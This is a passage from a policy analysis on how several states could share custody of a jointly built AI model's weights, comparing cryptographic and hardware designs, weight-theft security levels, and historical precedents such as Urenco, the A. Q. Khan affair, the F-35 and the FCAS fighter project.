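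Homomorphic encryption is slow. Chrapek and colleagues report that such calculations can take up to 10,000 times as long as ordinary ones, and that even simple image recognition takes minutes. If the joint model normally produced 50 tokens per second and ran 10,000 times slower, each token would take 200 seconds and a 300-token answer almost 17 hours. Homomorphic encryption alone also doesn't show whether the operator has tampered with the calculation.

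Secure multi-party computation is another method, in which several parties calculate with shares of secret numbers. Multiplying a secret by a known number is easy, because each party can multiply its own share without talking to the others. If each state in the earlier example doubles its share, the shares 10, 2 and 5 become 9, 4 and 10 modulo 11. Any two of these give 3, which is twice the secret (14) modulo 11.

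Multiplying two secret numbers is harder, because the states have to exchange messages. The results of a language model's first layer are secret, and the next layer multiplies them by more secret weights, so the states would need to communicate many times for every token. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) says investors who pool money for one model might use both methods, but lists applying the methods to shared models as an unsolved problem. Neither method is realistic today for a model with a trillion parameters.

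### Dividing the layers between countries

The partners could also divide the model itself, so that no state would have all of it. A language model consists of layers, and each layer passes its results to the next. A could hold the first third of the layers, B the middle third and C the last. To produce a token, A would run its layers and send the results to B, B would run its layers and send the results to C, and C would send the finished token back to A.

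*Secure Multiparty Generative AI* (2024) proposes a similar system in which servers hold different parts of a model without knowing which layers they have. As long as one server is honest, the others can't put the whole model together. To catch a server that returns false results, the system compares short fingerprints of the outputs from several servers.

Distance would slow the model down, though the delay is tolerable for nearby countries. Light travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond in optical fibre. If A, B and C are each 1,000 kilometres apart, the loop through all three adds at least 15 milliseconds to each token and seven and a half seconds to a 500-token answer. A loop of 40,000 kilometres, which might be needed to connect founders in North America, Europe, Japan and Australia, would add 100 seconds. If each layer passes on 16,000 two-byte numbers, only 32 kilobytes per token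 cross each border. The machines could serve other users while they wait, so the delay wouldn't necessarily reduce the total number of answers.

The more serious drawback is that any of the three states can stop the model for everyone by turning off its own machines. The design does, however, reduce A's power to use the model secretly.

Overlapping parts would help. A could hold the first and second thirds of the model, B the second and third, and C the third and first. Any two states could then run the whole model without the remaining state. But each state would hold two-thirds of the weights, which, unlike a share in Shamir's scheme, would reveal a great deal. A might be able to train replacements for the missing layers at much less than the original cost, though how much less is unclear and would depend on which layers were missing.

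### A copy for every member

The simplest way to protect C from a lockout is to give it a complete, readable copy of the weights, much as Belfield's licensing system would send them to approved bodies in each member state.

The technology is simple. The operator encrypts the file for each recipient and sends it. Each recipient then computes a fingerprint to check that the copies match. C then needs its own processors to run the model, and regular updates if the project keeps improving it.

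Giving each partner a complete copy of the model prevents a lockout because each can then act alone. That also means any partner could fine-tune the model for cyberattacks or secretly pass it to a state outside the partnership. Partners therefore can't fully have both independence from each other and a veto over each other's use.

A compromise is to give each state a sealed copy, meaning an encrypted copy with enough protected hardware to run it, while still requiring two of the three states to approve the loader. If A cuts the power, B and C can start the model on B's machines the same day. No state can open its copy alone unless it defeats the hardware protection, but each has physical control of the hardware it hosts. This arrangement costs more because the partners need three sets of processors, and it doesn't protect C if A and B act together against it.

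### Escrow in a neutral state

Partners who can't afford three sites could leave a copy of the weights with a neutral party. Software companies often do this with source code. An escrow agent keeps the code and gives it to the customer if the supplier goes bankrupt or stops maintaining the product. Belfield compares custody of a joint model to the international "nuclear bank" that President Eisenhower suggested to control fissile material. None of the main plans for a joint AI project seems to specify how an escrow of weights would work.

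A readable copy would give the neutral state, N, the same power that the partners want to deny A, so N should hold only an encrypted copy. N could also hold one of four key shares, with any three needed to open the file. A, B and C could then open it together without N, but any two of them would need N's agreement, and N couldn't open it with only one partner. If A locked out the others, B and C could ask N to confirm that the conditions for release had been met, perhaps based on an arbitrator's order.

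Escrow is slow. B and C would have to prove their case, collect the file and find processors, while A might keep running its own copy. The deposit must also be current. If the operator deposits a new version monthly, B and C might get a model that is a month old. They should check each deposit when it arrives by having a loader open it and run the model on some test questions, since an encrypted file of random numbers looks the same as an encrypted model.

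N's neutrality may not last either. A could threaten N's trade or chip supply, and N's government could change. The partners could reduce this risk by storing the encrypted file in one neutral state and giving the fourth key share to another.

### Shutdown switches

The designs above control who can open the model. Forethought's plan would also give the leaders of all the founding states switches to shut down the project's data centres, half of which would be in the United States. These switches serve the same purpose as the encrypted weights.

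A shutdown switch that any one state can use is quick but easy to misuse. Suppose each of nine founders has a 2 per cent chance in any year of shutting the project down by mistake or during an unrelated quarrel. If these events are independent, the chance that at least one founder does so in a given year is almost 17 per cent. Requiring several states to act together would reduce this risk but make the switch slower.

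Forethought concedes in a footnote that the United States might not accept the switches. It offers a milder version in which each founder owns some of the processors and can destroy only those. Destroying them would punish a state that took over the project but might not stop that state from continuing. If the United States owned half the processors and had a readable copy of the weights, it could continue with its own half.

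No switch can destroy a copy that A has already moved to another data centre. A could also cut the cable that carries the shutdown command, but this would not keep the machines running if their chips needed regular permission to continue. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes a design in which a special part of the chip holds a digital licence that a regulator renews from time to time. If the licence expires, the chip slows down or stops. A, B and C could renew the licence together with a threshold signature, so that no single state could stop the machines by refusing to sign.

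*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* also describes proposals, including one by Belfield, under which a large training run can't start until every required party has signed it cryptographically. This would stop A from secretly using the joint cluster to train a successor. If all three partners must sign, though, any of them can block the next model until it gets what it wants.

### What the partners could build today

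A, B and C could build the sealed copies for a finished model. Secret sharing, envelope encryption, reproducible builds, protected chips and consortium voting software all exist, though there is no public sign that anyone has combined them for a frontier model owned by several states. The partners would have to write and audit the link between the quorum and the loader themselves. If they used chips from several manufacturers, they would also need their own method of comparing attestations, because the industry has no common standard, according to *AI Security Priorities*.

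The quorum should approve use for long periods, perhaps 30 days at a time, so that a short dispute doesn't interrupt hospital services. The partners also need a plan for lost key shares. In a two-of-three scheme, they can replace one lost share, but if two are lost, nobody can open the model again.

The table assumes that A is the host and that the operator has kept no readable copy from training, which B and C can't yet verify. "Quorum" means any two of the three states.

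| Design | Theft by outsiders | Secret use by the host | Denial of access to a partner | Deadlock | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quorum key, protected hardware only in A | A stolen file is useless without two shares | Harder, but A controls the hardware | No protection, as A can turn the machines off | Two refusals stop the model | Parts exist |
| Quorum key, sealed copies in all three states | Same, but with three sites to defend | Harder, but each host controls its own hardware | Any two states can continue; one alone can't | Two refusals stop the model | Parts exist |
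| Homomorphic encryption with a quorum key | The weights are never readable while the model runs | A can't read any answer alone | A can still turn the machines off | Two refusals make the answers unreadable | Research; far too slow |
| One third of the layers in each state | A thief needs all three parts | A lacks two thirds of the model | Any state can stop the model for everyone | One refusal stops the model | Research for a model of this size |
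| Readable copy for each state | A thief needs only one copy | No protection, and B and C can do the same | Best protection, if each state has processors | None, as nobody needs consent | Exists |
| Encrypted copy in a neutral state, with A running the service | Little added risk from the encrypted copy | No protection, as A runs its own copy | Access returns after a delay, if the partner has processors | Possible if N and a partner refuse | Parts exist; no detailed plan |
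| Shutdown switch for each state | No protection | Stops use on the joint cluster only | Any state can stop the model for everyone | None for stopping; restarting may need consent | Power switches exist; chip licences are research |

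## Does sharing control make the weights easier to steal?

Splitting custody restrains A, but it may also help an outside state steal the model. Forethought lists arguments in both directions. An international project has more participants than one run by the American government alone, which could make secrets harder to keep. It also has more government involvement than private companies, which could improve security.

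Both arguments can be right, because they compare the joint project with different alternatives. If A, B and C would otherwise train three separate models, a thief would have three targets anyway. The risk then depends mainly on how many places have weights that someone could read, and how secure each one is. The joint project may also change who wants to steal. C has less reason to steal a model it can already use, and Forethought proposes giving well-behaved non-members a share of the profits, partly so that they don't try.

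### Five levels of security

RAND (2024), an American research organisation, interviewed some 30 experts and listed 38 ways to steal a model's weights, from guessing passwords to bribery and armed break-ins. One way is to find another copy with weaker protection. RAND then defined five security levels (SL1 to SL5) according to which attackers a system could probably stop.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Some of the measures |
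|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Multifactor login, records of who had access |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights only on servers, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and disloyal employees | Few people with access, software that makes copying hard, two independent layers of defence |
| SL4 | Most ordinary operations by leading state hackers | Hardware limits on outgoing data, protected chips, four layers |
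| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, protection like that for top-secret files, eight layers |

The experts largely agreed about the two lowest levels and disagreed sharply about the two highest. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a leading state that made the theft a top priority. RAND considered SL5 impossible in 2024 and expected it to require help from national security agencies.

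Outsiders can't tell exactly which level the leading developers meet, because companies keep most details of their security secret. None appears to have claimed SL5. When Anthropic tightened its security in May 2025, it required two people to approve access to the weights and began limiting how much data could leave its systems, but it did not promise to stop a state that specifically targeted the company. According to *Security*, an undated talk on data centres published by the research organisation FAR.AI, developers sometimes still kept weights on researchers' own hardware and laptops.

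*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a first draft of requirements for the highest security level, SL5, written with advice from security staff at several leading developers. The task force behind it wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, so it evidently thinks they are still some way from it.

### What a joint site would need

The draft standard assumes an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to a billion dollars. It is meant for a company rather than a group of states, but several of its rules would significantly change the project of A, B and C.

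Under the draft, the weights stay in "enclaves", each inside a single facility with no connection to outside networks. The hardware limits how fast data can leave an enclave, so a thief who defeats every other defence still can't get the file out quickly. If the limit were one megabyte per second, the model could still send out about 250,000 tokens of text per second, but copying its two terabytes of weights would take 23 days. Some of RAND's experts considered such limits extremely useful and cheap, while others thought they would be ineffective and would seriously hamper legitimate work.

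A limit on outgoing data would rule out some ways of splitting custody. If A, B and C each ran a third of the model's layers, 32 kilobytes would cross each border for every token. At one megabyte per second, the whole service could produce only 31 tokens per second, enough for one or two users. Backup copies would be easier, because the draft requires larger transfers to travel on encrypted disks, so a courier could still take B a daily checkpoint. But Thiergart and colleagues warn that training one model across several sites may be infeasible under this rule.

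B's hospitals couldn't query the model over the internet either, because every terminal has to be inside a specially built secure area. B and C could each build such an area in their own country and connect to the others over an encrypted line. Encrypted lines can link secure areas in different cities, but the draft doesn't settle whether anyone can secure a long-distance line against a leading state, even with two encryption devices from different suppliers. The partners may therefore have to choose between SL5 and an online service for ordinary users, or keep only their newest model at SL5.

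Thiergart and colleagues also doubt that companies can vet their staff well enough without government help. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) cites RAND's similar doubts about private security in explaining why the American government might seek more control over AI development. *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* (Nevo) proposes a national effort to reach SL5. Hastings-Woodhouse and Nevo both consider a single country's project.

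In a joint project hosted by A, A's agencies would provide much of the state protection. Its intelligence service would help design the defences of a site that B and C want to protect partly from A itself. RAND warns that securing weights is significantly harder in countries whose intelligence services have a history of operating against targets on their own soil. B and C could also bring in their own agencies, if all three states were willing to show each other how they protect secrets.

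### Nine copies or nine key shares

Suppose that nine states take part, as in Forethought's plan, and that each has a 2 per cent chance of a breach per year, independently of the others. If all nine have readable copies, the chance that the weights leak is 1 − 0.98⁹, or about 17 per cent, in one year and about 42 per cent over three years.

Now suppose that each state has only one share of a key, and that a thief with the encrypted file needs six shares to open it. The probability that a particular six of the nine states suffer breaches and the other three do not is 0.02⁶ × 0.98³. There are 84 ways to choose the six states. Multiplying by 84, and adding the much smaller chances of seven, eight or nine breaches, gives about five in a billion per year.

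That figure makes the design look far safer than it is, partly because it holds only if shares stolen in one year are useless in the next. If the partners don't refresh the shares, a thief has three years to collect six of them, and the probability of succeeding in that time rises to about three in a million.

A single flaw could also expose all nine states, because they would probably use similar chips and the same key-management software. If theft through such a flaw has only a one in 1,000 chance of happening each year, it is still some 200,000 times as likely as six independent breaches. Something similar happened in May 2020, when intruders used stolen login details to get into supercomputers in several European countries. Many researchers had accounts at more than one centre, which helped the intruders move between them.

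The calculation also leaves out theft from a site where the model is running. Such a site has already decrypted the weights, so a thief who breaks in doesn't need the key shares. The table assumes that such a breach exposes the weights. Protected hardware would lower that risk by an unknown amount.

| Arrangement | Yearly risk of theft if breaches are independent | Yearly risk if all breaches happen together |
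|---|---|---|
| Nine readable copies | 17 per cent | 2 per cent |
| Three running sites, key split nine ways | 6 per cent | 2 per cent |
| One running site, key split nine ways | 2 per cent | 2 per cent |
| Key split nine ways, model never running | Five in a billion | 2 per cent |

Splitting the key still helps because it lets nine states share control without adding eight more places where someone could steal a readable copy of the weights. However, it can't make the weights safer than they are at the site where the model runs.

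For nine readable copies to be as safe together as one copy with a 2 per cent risk of theft, each would need a risk of about 0.22 per cent, roughly a ninth as high. But if a company working alone faced a 20 per cent risk, nine copies with state protection and a 2 per cent risk each would together be slightly safer than the company's single copy. Nobody has reliable figures for any of these risks, so these calculations are useful for comparing designs, not for predicting thefts.

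The nine custodians would also differ in how careful they are. If eight each have a 1 per cent risk of theft and the ninth has a 15 per cent risk, the total risk is 22 per cent. Removing the ninth state's copy would cut the total to 8 per cent, which the other eight could hardly achieve by improving their own security. But proposing this to a state that is helping to pay for the project would be awkward.

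### The rules at Urenco

The closest historical case is Urenco, which Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands set up in the early 1970s to enrich uranium for power stations. Its centrifuges spin uranium gas at high speed to separate the lighter atoms, which sustain a chain reaction, from the heavier ones. The same machines can make material for bombs. The three states wanted to share this commercially valuable technology among themselves and keep it from almost everyone else.

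They needed a security agreement before they could negotiate properly. The *Interim Agreement on security procedures and classification* (1970) recognised that they might have to exchange secret information about their progress to find out whether cooperation was possible. A, B and C would face the same difficulty if the operator wanted to build on its own unpublished methods.

The main agreement, the Treaty of Almelo, is printed in HMSO's *Collaboration in the Development and Exploitation of the Gas Centrifuge Process* (1971). It set up a Joint Committee with one representative from each state, and all the committee's decisions had to be unanimous. The committee ruled on secrecy, approved the sites of major plants, and decided whether information, licences or equipment could leave the three countries. Each state could therefore veto any transfer to an outsider.

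Each state handled day-to-day security itself, protecting the shared secrets under its own rules for material of the same grade. Those rules had to meet a minimum standard that all three states had agreed on. A state could not lower the grade of a secret document it received without the consent of the state that had produced it. The states sent documents across borders by diplomatic bag, which would also suit a drive of encrypted weights.

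Under the treaty, for example, before someone from Britain could enter a restricted area in the Netherlands, the British authorities had to confirm in writing that they had cleared the visitor, for how long, and up to which grade of secrecy. If a secret leaked, the state where it happened had to inform the others without delay. Only that state could investigate and prosecute, but the others could submit evidence and had a right to hear the outcome.

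The treaty's security annex also gave no partner the right to inspect another's precautions. The Joint Committee could only call for reports from the national agencies responsible.

### What A. Q. Khan took

Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, joined the Amsterdam engineering laboratory FDO, a subcontractor of the Dutch partner in Urenco, in 1972. He had only a limited security clearance, but he was soon visiting the enrichment plant at Almelo. In late 1974 he spent 16 days there helping to translate German documents about some of the most advanced centrifuges. He had already offered his help to Pakistan's prime minister after India's first nuclear test that May.

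Khan's colleague Frits Veerman, a photographer, became suspicious after seeing secret centrifuge drawings at Khan's home and warned his superiors. In October 1975 FDO moved Khan away from centrifuge work. In December Khan left for Pakistan and did not return to his job.

Khan took designs of Dutch and German centrifuges and knowledge of the companies that made their parts. Pakistan based its first centrifuge on a Dutch design and its second on a German one, and it tested nuclear weapons in 1998. Khan's network later sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. He always denied stealing anything. An Amsterdam court convicted him in his absence in 1983 of trying to obtain secret information, but an appeals court overturned the verdict because he had not properly received the summons.

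West Germany lost secrets through a Dutch subcontractor that it did not supervise. The treaty's visitor rules helped little, because Khan worked for a Dutch company and was subject to Dutch security. The security annex had no specific rule for citizens of a fourth state employed by a partner's contractor.

The rule on prosecution also left the other partners dependent on Dutch decisions. Ruud Lubbers, the Dutch economics minister when Khan left, said in 2005 that the CIA had asked the Netherlands not to arrest Khan so that it could keep watching him. If that is true, the only state that could prosecute him had its own reasons to wait.

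The affair became public in 1979. That June, the Joint Committee asked Urenco to report on how the partner countries were applying the secrecy rules. *Pages 165-171 from FCO 96/1077* (2023), an archive's description of a letter from that December, shows that the committee's own working group on security objected because it thought it should have been given the job instead of the company. Nine years after signing the treaty, the partners still hadn't settled who should check how they applied the rules.

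### Centrifuges as black boxes

Urenco's states later found a way to let others use their centrifuges without showing how to make them. *URENCO Vertrag von Washington* (2012) reproduces their treaty with the United States, which set a framework for an American joint venture using Urenco's process. Centrifuges of this type now enrich uranium in New Mexico and, under another treaty, in France. A company jointly owned by Urenco and the French firm Orano makes and installs them. The plants' operators get the enriched uranium but not the design secrets, an arrangement the industry calls a "black box".

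With a sealed copy of the joint model, C would be in a similar position to the centrifuge customer, since it could run the model but not read its weights. However, the centrifuges can run for years without the supplier's permission, so a sealed copy that needs a new approval every 30 days would leave C more exposed to a lockout than the centrifuge customer.

A black box also protects weights less well than it protects centrifuges. Someone who takes a centrifuge apart may learn how it works but must still build thousands of them. A thief who breaks the protection on one sealed copy of a model has the whole model, and the other partners may never notice.

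### From centrifuges to weights

Notes and drawings held much of what Pakistan needed to build centrifuges, and Khan could carry them. A thief can't write down a trillion weights, so limits on outgoing data can protect a model in a way they could never have protected centrifuge designs. But if those limits fail, the theft does harm much sooner. Pakistan spent years buying parts and building machines, which gave other governments a chance to block some of its purchases. Someone who stole a readable model could start using it the same day.

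Algorithmic know-how is more like centrifuge technology than weights are. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) finds that an outsider can learn some valuable methods from a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen. Such knowledge is also scattered across code, documents and people's heads, so nobody can lock it in one building. RAND identifies 44 ways it could leak.

Stolen weights lose their value sooner than stolen centrifuge designs. Iran was still running centrifuges descended from Khan's designs four decades after he left the Netherlands, whereas newer models would probably overtake a stolen one within a year or two. Security that delays a theft by 18 months could therefore protect most of a model's value, though the same delay would have done little to stop the spread of centrifuges.

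Urenco's experience with subcontractors applies almost directly to a shared cluster, which needs outside firms to repair chips, maintain the cooling system and write software. Each partner that hosts a copy of the weights also brings its own contractors. The treaty should require every state to apply the common security standard to its contractors and to tell the others which of them can access the weights. It should also give the other partners a role in investigating any leak, because the state at fault may prefer to conceal it.

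### Vetting staff from several countries

Thiergart and colleagues propose sorting all staff into five levels by what they can access. People at the highest level, who handle the weights, would fill in a long disclosure form modelled on the American government's, sit for interviews along with their referees, and go through the checks again every 13 months. Two of them would have to be present whenever anyone is in the secure area, and they would have to escort everyone else.

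Companies can do these checks only with records that the law lets them see. Governments have police and intelligence files, but usually only on people who have lived in their own country. Under the Almelo arrangement, each state vouched for its own people, and this is probably the only practical approach for A, B and C too. The project then depends on whichever partner vets least carefully. During the Second World War, the United States accepted Britain's clearance of the physicist Klaus Fuchs, who gave atomic bomb secrets to the Soviet Union.

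Forethought chose the five English-speaking founders in its plan partly because they already have arrangements for sharing sensitive information. The other four founders would have to adapt to those arrangements. Japan, for example, introduced a clearance system for economic and technological secrets only in 2025.

Citizens of states outside the project are harder to vet, because the government with the most useful records on them may want to steal the model. Excluding them all would lose the project many good researchers, and a partner's own citizens can be spies too. It would be more sensible to reserve the few jobs with direct access to the weights for people whom at least one partner can vet thoroughly, and to open most other jobs to anyone who passes ordinary checks.

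Some staff on a joint project may also be loyal to one of the partners. RAND's list of attacks includes placing a spy inside the organisation, usually through the hiring process. If the treaty entitles each state to a quota of jobs, a state's intelligence service can nominate its own candidate. Giving each partner a veto over the others' candidates would reduce this risk, but A could then use security as an excuse to reject C's best engineers. A small panel from all three states could review rejections, and C should always be able to nominate someone else.

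RAND's experts disagreed strongly about how many people should have access to the weights. Some insisted on a few dozen at most, while others found this unnecessary or unworkable. If each person has a one in 1,000 chance per year of being willing to leak the model, the chance that at least one is willing is 2 per cent with 20 people and 18 per cent with 200. If stealing the weights takes two people, the chance that at least two are willing is 0.02 per cent with 20 people and 1.7 per cent with 200. A two-person rule therefore helps a great deal, but much less if each partner brings a large team.

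### Inspection without access

C can't trust the security of A's site without inspecting it, but every inspector is one more person who might leak something. The same problem arose at centrifuge plants, where international nuclear inspectors needed to check that nobody was making bomb material but might learn how the machines worked. In 1983 the inspectorates and the states with the technology agreed that inspectors may enter the centrifuge halls at short notice, but only a limited number of times a year and under conditions that protect the design.

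C can check much of what it needs to without access to the weights. Its inspectors can test the doors and alarms, read the access records, count the authorised copies, examine the loader's source code and try to break in. They should do this in rooms where no research is visible, because a glance at a screen could reveal more about the project's methods than about its weights.

For the work that does involve the weights, C's people could replace some of A's instead of joining them. If the site needs 20 custodians and the partners divide the posts in proportion to their funding, A fills ten, B six and C four. The treaty could require the two people in the secure area to come from different states. The number of people with access stays at 20, each partner sees what the others do, and an outside spy service would have to recruit people from two countries. A custodian from C would also notice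 if the operator tried to make an unauthorised copy at that site, but a visiting inspector would probably miss it.

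## Do control terms decide whether states pay in and stay?

Guards, inspectors and protected chips add to the cost of the joint model, and C has to commit its share before the model exists. Economic theory predicts that C will pay less, or nothing, if another partner could later cut it off. The history of joint bomb, uranium and fighter projects supports part of that prediction, but states have also paid large sums for things they did not control.

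### The hold-up problem

A hold-up problem arises when one party must spend money it can't recover before it knows how its partner will behave. Once C has paid for its share of the cluster, the money is in A's buildings and chips. A can then demand better terms, and C will usually give in, because even a poor deal is better than losing the model. If C foresees this, it may refuse to invest, even though all three states would have gained from the project.

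A complete contract would prevent hold-up by fixing everyone's rights in every situation. In 1986 the economists Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart assumed that nobody can write such a contract, and defined ownership as residual control, the right to decide whatever the contract leaves open. Hart and John Moore extended the theory to larger groups in 1990. In both models, the party with residual control does better in later bargaining and so has more reason to invest, while the others have less.

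Suppose, using invented numbers, that C pays 10 for a model that is worth 16 to it. If A may cut C off as soon as training ends, and does so with probability p, C's expected benefit is 16 × (1 − p), which is more than 10 only if p is below 37.5 per cent. Now suppose C has its own copy, which would still be worth 12 without the operator's updates and support. C then gets at least 12 for its 10, so it joins even if a cut-off is certain. The table applies the same calculation to weaker fallbacks.

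| What C has left after a cut-off | Value to C | C joins if the risk of a cut-off is |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | Below 37.5 per cent |
| Engineers who worked on the training run | 4 | Below 50 per cent |
| An old checkpoint | 8 | Below 75 per cent |
| A current copy and processors to run it | 12 | Any level |

A can profit from the threat without carrying it out. If C has no copy, it stands to lose 16, so it would rather pay another 8 than lose access. It would then have spent 18 on a model worth 16. With a copy worth 12, C stands to lose only 4. If it again paid half of what it stood to lose, it would have spent 12 in total and still come out ahead by 4.

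Hart and Moore's theory is also an argument against giving every owner a veto, because each could then block the others to demand better terms. For a factory, the usual alternative is to put one party in control and accept that the others will invest less. Weights are different because C can have a working copy without taking A's away. A still loses some exclusivity and faces a greater risk of theft, so it may ask C for a larger contribution.

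Funders can also hold up the host. Once A has bought half the chips, B can withhold its next payment until it gets better terms. But paying in instalments also protects funders. If C pays 5 before training and 5 once it has access, a cut-off costs it only the first 5, so it will join as long as the risk of a cut-off is below about 55 per cent.

### Britain and the atomic bomb

Britain joined the American atomic bomb project in August 1943, when Winston Churchill and Franklin Roosevelt signed the Quebec Agreement. The two governments agreed to share their work and never to use the bomb against each other. Each also needed the other's consent to use it against anyone else or to pass information to others. Britain contributed early research and several dozen scientists. Because the United States paid nearly all of the roughly two billion dollar cost, Churchill gave up any claim to post-war industrial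 benefits beyond what the American president considered fair. In September 1944 the two leaders signed a second agreement to continue full collaboration after the war until both sides agreed to end it.

Both papers were secret, and neither was a treaty approved by the Senate. In August 1946 Congress passed the Atomic Energy Act, which barred the government from sharing most nuclear information with any other country. Few members of Congress knew what Roosevelt had promised. Britain could not enforce the promise, and the plants that made the bomb material were all in the United States.

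Britain did have its scientists' know-how. Several had worked at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb, and one of them, William Penney, led the design of a British bomb. Britain built its own plants and tested the bomb in October 1952. This case matches the second row of the table above, where C has little left except experienced people. Full cooperation with the United States resumed only in 1958, when Britain had also tested a hydrogen bomb and had more to offer.

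Britain joined the wartime atomic bomb project despite weak terms because it could hardly afford to build the plants alone during the war. The terms mattered more afterwards, when the United States cut off cooperation and so helped persuade British ministers that they needed their own bomb.

### Iran's share in Eurodif

Eurodif was a uranium-enrichment company that France set up in 1973 with several other European states. Sweden soon withdrew, and in 1975 Iran acquired an indirect 10 per cent stake through a joint company with France. Iran also lent about a billion dollars to build the plant at Tricastin in southern France. In return it was to get 10 per cent of the enriched uranium.

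After the 1979 revolution, Iran's new government cancelled most of its nuclear programme, stopped its payments and asked for the loan back. France later refused to deliver any uranium. The dispute lasted until 1991, when France agreed to a settlement that brought its repayments to about 1.6 billion dollars, including interest. Iran remained a shareholder but got no enriched uranium from the plant.

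Iranian officials have often cited Eurodif as a reason to enrich uranium at home. The case is weak evidence that a host will cheat a loyal partner, because the argument suits those officials and Iran had broken its own commitments first. But it does show that owning a share in a company does little to secure a supply of its product. Urenco's three founders avoided this dependence because each ended up with an enrichment plant on its own territory.

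### Britain, Turkey and the F-35

The F-35 is an American stealth fighter that Lockheed Martin developed with money from eight partner countries. Britain paid the most of the eight, about two billion dollars. In 2005 and 2006 it demanded access to the software and other technology it would need to maintain and upgrade the aircraft without American permission. Britain's procurement minister, Paul Drayson, told a US Senate committee in March 2006 that Britain could not buy the aircraft without that access.

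Britain made this threat before signing the agreement on production, when it still had some leverage. In May 2006 President Bush and Prime Minister Blair announced that Britain would be able to operate, upgrade and maintain its aircraft independently, and Britain signed in December. It did not get full control, and in November 2009 an American programme official told Reuters that no partner would receive the source code. Britain bought the aircraft anyway. It was building carriers for the version that lands vertically, and no other modern fighter could do that.

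Turkey contributed 175 million dollars to developing the F-35 and planned to buy 100 of the aircraft, and its companies made hundreds of the parts. It formally took ownership of its first F-35 in June 2018, but that aircraft and those that followed stayed in the United States for pilot training. In July 2019 Turkey began receiving Russian air-defence missiles, which the American government feared could help Russia learn how to detect the F-35. The United States removed Turkey from the programme that month and never let the aircraft leave. The US Air Force later bought eight other F-35s that Lockheed Martin had been building for Turkey. The Turkish government said it had paid about 1.4 billion dollars in total.

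Turkey therefore owned aircraft it could not use, because they were on American soil. But American officials had repeatedly warned Turkey about the Russian missiles, so other partners could reasonably conclude that they would not be treated the same way.

### Why the Franco-German fighter failed

The Future Combat Air System (FCAS) was supposed to give France, Germany and Spain a common fighter by about 2040, along with drones and a data network called the combat cloud. France and Germany launched it in 2017. Antena 3's *Avionul european al viitorului e istorie*, a Romanian news report, gives an estimated cost of 80 to 100 billion euros. The partners had spent about 4 billion by June 2026, according to Tech Times' *Germany Kills €100 Billion FCAS Fighter at ILA Berlin* (2026), though that figure is rough.

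The French company Dassault was to lead on the fighter, while Airbus, which represented Germany and later Spain as well, would lead on the drones and the combat cloud. The companies then argued about management, the division of work and intellectual property. Antena 3, citing the German broadcaster ZDF, reported that Dassault refused to give Airbus patents or sensitive information. Portal Obronny's *Koniec programu FCAS. Francja ujawnia plany budowy następcy Rafale* reports that Dassault wanted 80 per cent of the project because of its technological lead, while the German side insisted on the equal shares in the existing agreements.

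Each side risked contributing something that the other could then exploit. If Dassault shared its methods, it could not take them back, and Airbus might become a stronger competitor. If it didn't, Germany would partly fund a fighter that it could not modify without French help. Like Dassault, the operator of a joint AI model would have to choose whether to share its unpublished methods.

On 8 June 2026 Chancellor Friedrich Merz and President Emmanuel Macron agreed to end the joint fighter project, according to taz's *Merz und Macron beenden Zusammenarbeit an Kampfjet-Projekt* (2026). The German defence minister, Boris Pistorius, blamed the companies rather than the governments. But he also said the project's founders had paid too little attention to organisation and contracts, according to UA.News' *Pistorius links FCAS collapse to industrial disputes*.

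France and Germany also wanted different aircraft. In February 2026 Merz said France needed a fighter that could carry nuclear weapons and land on an aircraft carrier, and Germany did not. Macron's office replied that the three countries' military needs had not changed and had included the French nuclear mission from the start. Both statements are in Space Daily's *Airbus says will back two new European fighter jets 'if clients request'* (2026). If Macron's office is right, these differences alone can't explain why the project failed in its ninth year. But they probably made a compromise over control less attractive, since neither country would have got exactly the aircraft it wanted.

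France had a much better fallback than Germany. It is now developing its own fighter, which should fly conventional missions in 2040 (Defense News' *France to go it alone on next-gen combat aircraft after FCAS collapse* (2026)). Its air force chief told parliament that French teams would continue to use what they had learned from FCAS, and Dassault's chief executive says he could build the aircraft for well under 50 billion euros. France may still accept partners later, but it will define the aircraft first (Defence24's *France buries FCAS and moves alone on Rafale’s successor*). Pistorius says German industry can't manage such a project alone (AviationPros' *Germany’s Pistorius Wants Fighter Jet Partnership Decision by March* (2026)). The two countries still plan to work together on the combat cloud.

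A good fallback can therefore make a state more willing to join but less likely to stay. C is more willing to help pay for a model if it will get its own copy. But having that copy, and engineers who know how the operator trained the model, also makes it easier for C to leave before the next model.

### Will Germany pay for GCAP?

The Global Combat Air Programme (GCAP), the rival project of Britain, Italy and Japan, aims to have a fighter in service by 2035. The three countries' industries own equal shares of Edgewing, the joint company designing the aircraft. British officials have stressed "freedom of modification", meaning that each country can change its own aircraft without asking the others. Britain had fought for something similar on the F-35. Japan had reason to want it too, because in the 1980s the United States withheld flight-control software for a Japanese fighter based on an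 American design.

Equal shares in GCAP have not ended disputes over technology. In April 2025 Italy's defence minister, Guido Crosetto, accused Britain of failing to share its technology with Italy and Japan. But the three governments have continued to pay. In July 2026 they gave their companies a development contract worth 4.6 billion pounds (Kington, 2026, *Multibillion-dollar contract secures ‘major step forward’ for GCAP fighter jet*). The contract followed one for 686 million pounds in April and runs until the end of 2027 (Channel 24, *Великобритания, Италия и Япония выделили 4,6 миллиарда фунтов на истребитель шестого поколения*). Britain has also budgeted 8.6 billion pounds for GCAP over four years, including its share of the joint spending. GCAP has so far kept its members, which FCAS failed to do, but it has yet to produce an aircraft.

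Germany is deciding whether to join the GCAP fighter programme. Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, offered it a role on 8 October 2026, according to Le Journal de l’Aviation's *GCAP : Londres propose à l’Allemagne de rejoindre le programme d’avion de combat* (2026). Italy has offered Germany observer status, which Canada already has. The Financial Times reported that Italy wanted to keep Germany out of design and development, but the Italian defence ministry said its offer was not meant to limit Germany's later role (UA.News' *Italy offers Germany observer status in GCAP*).

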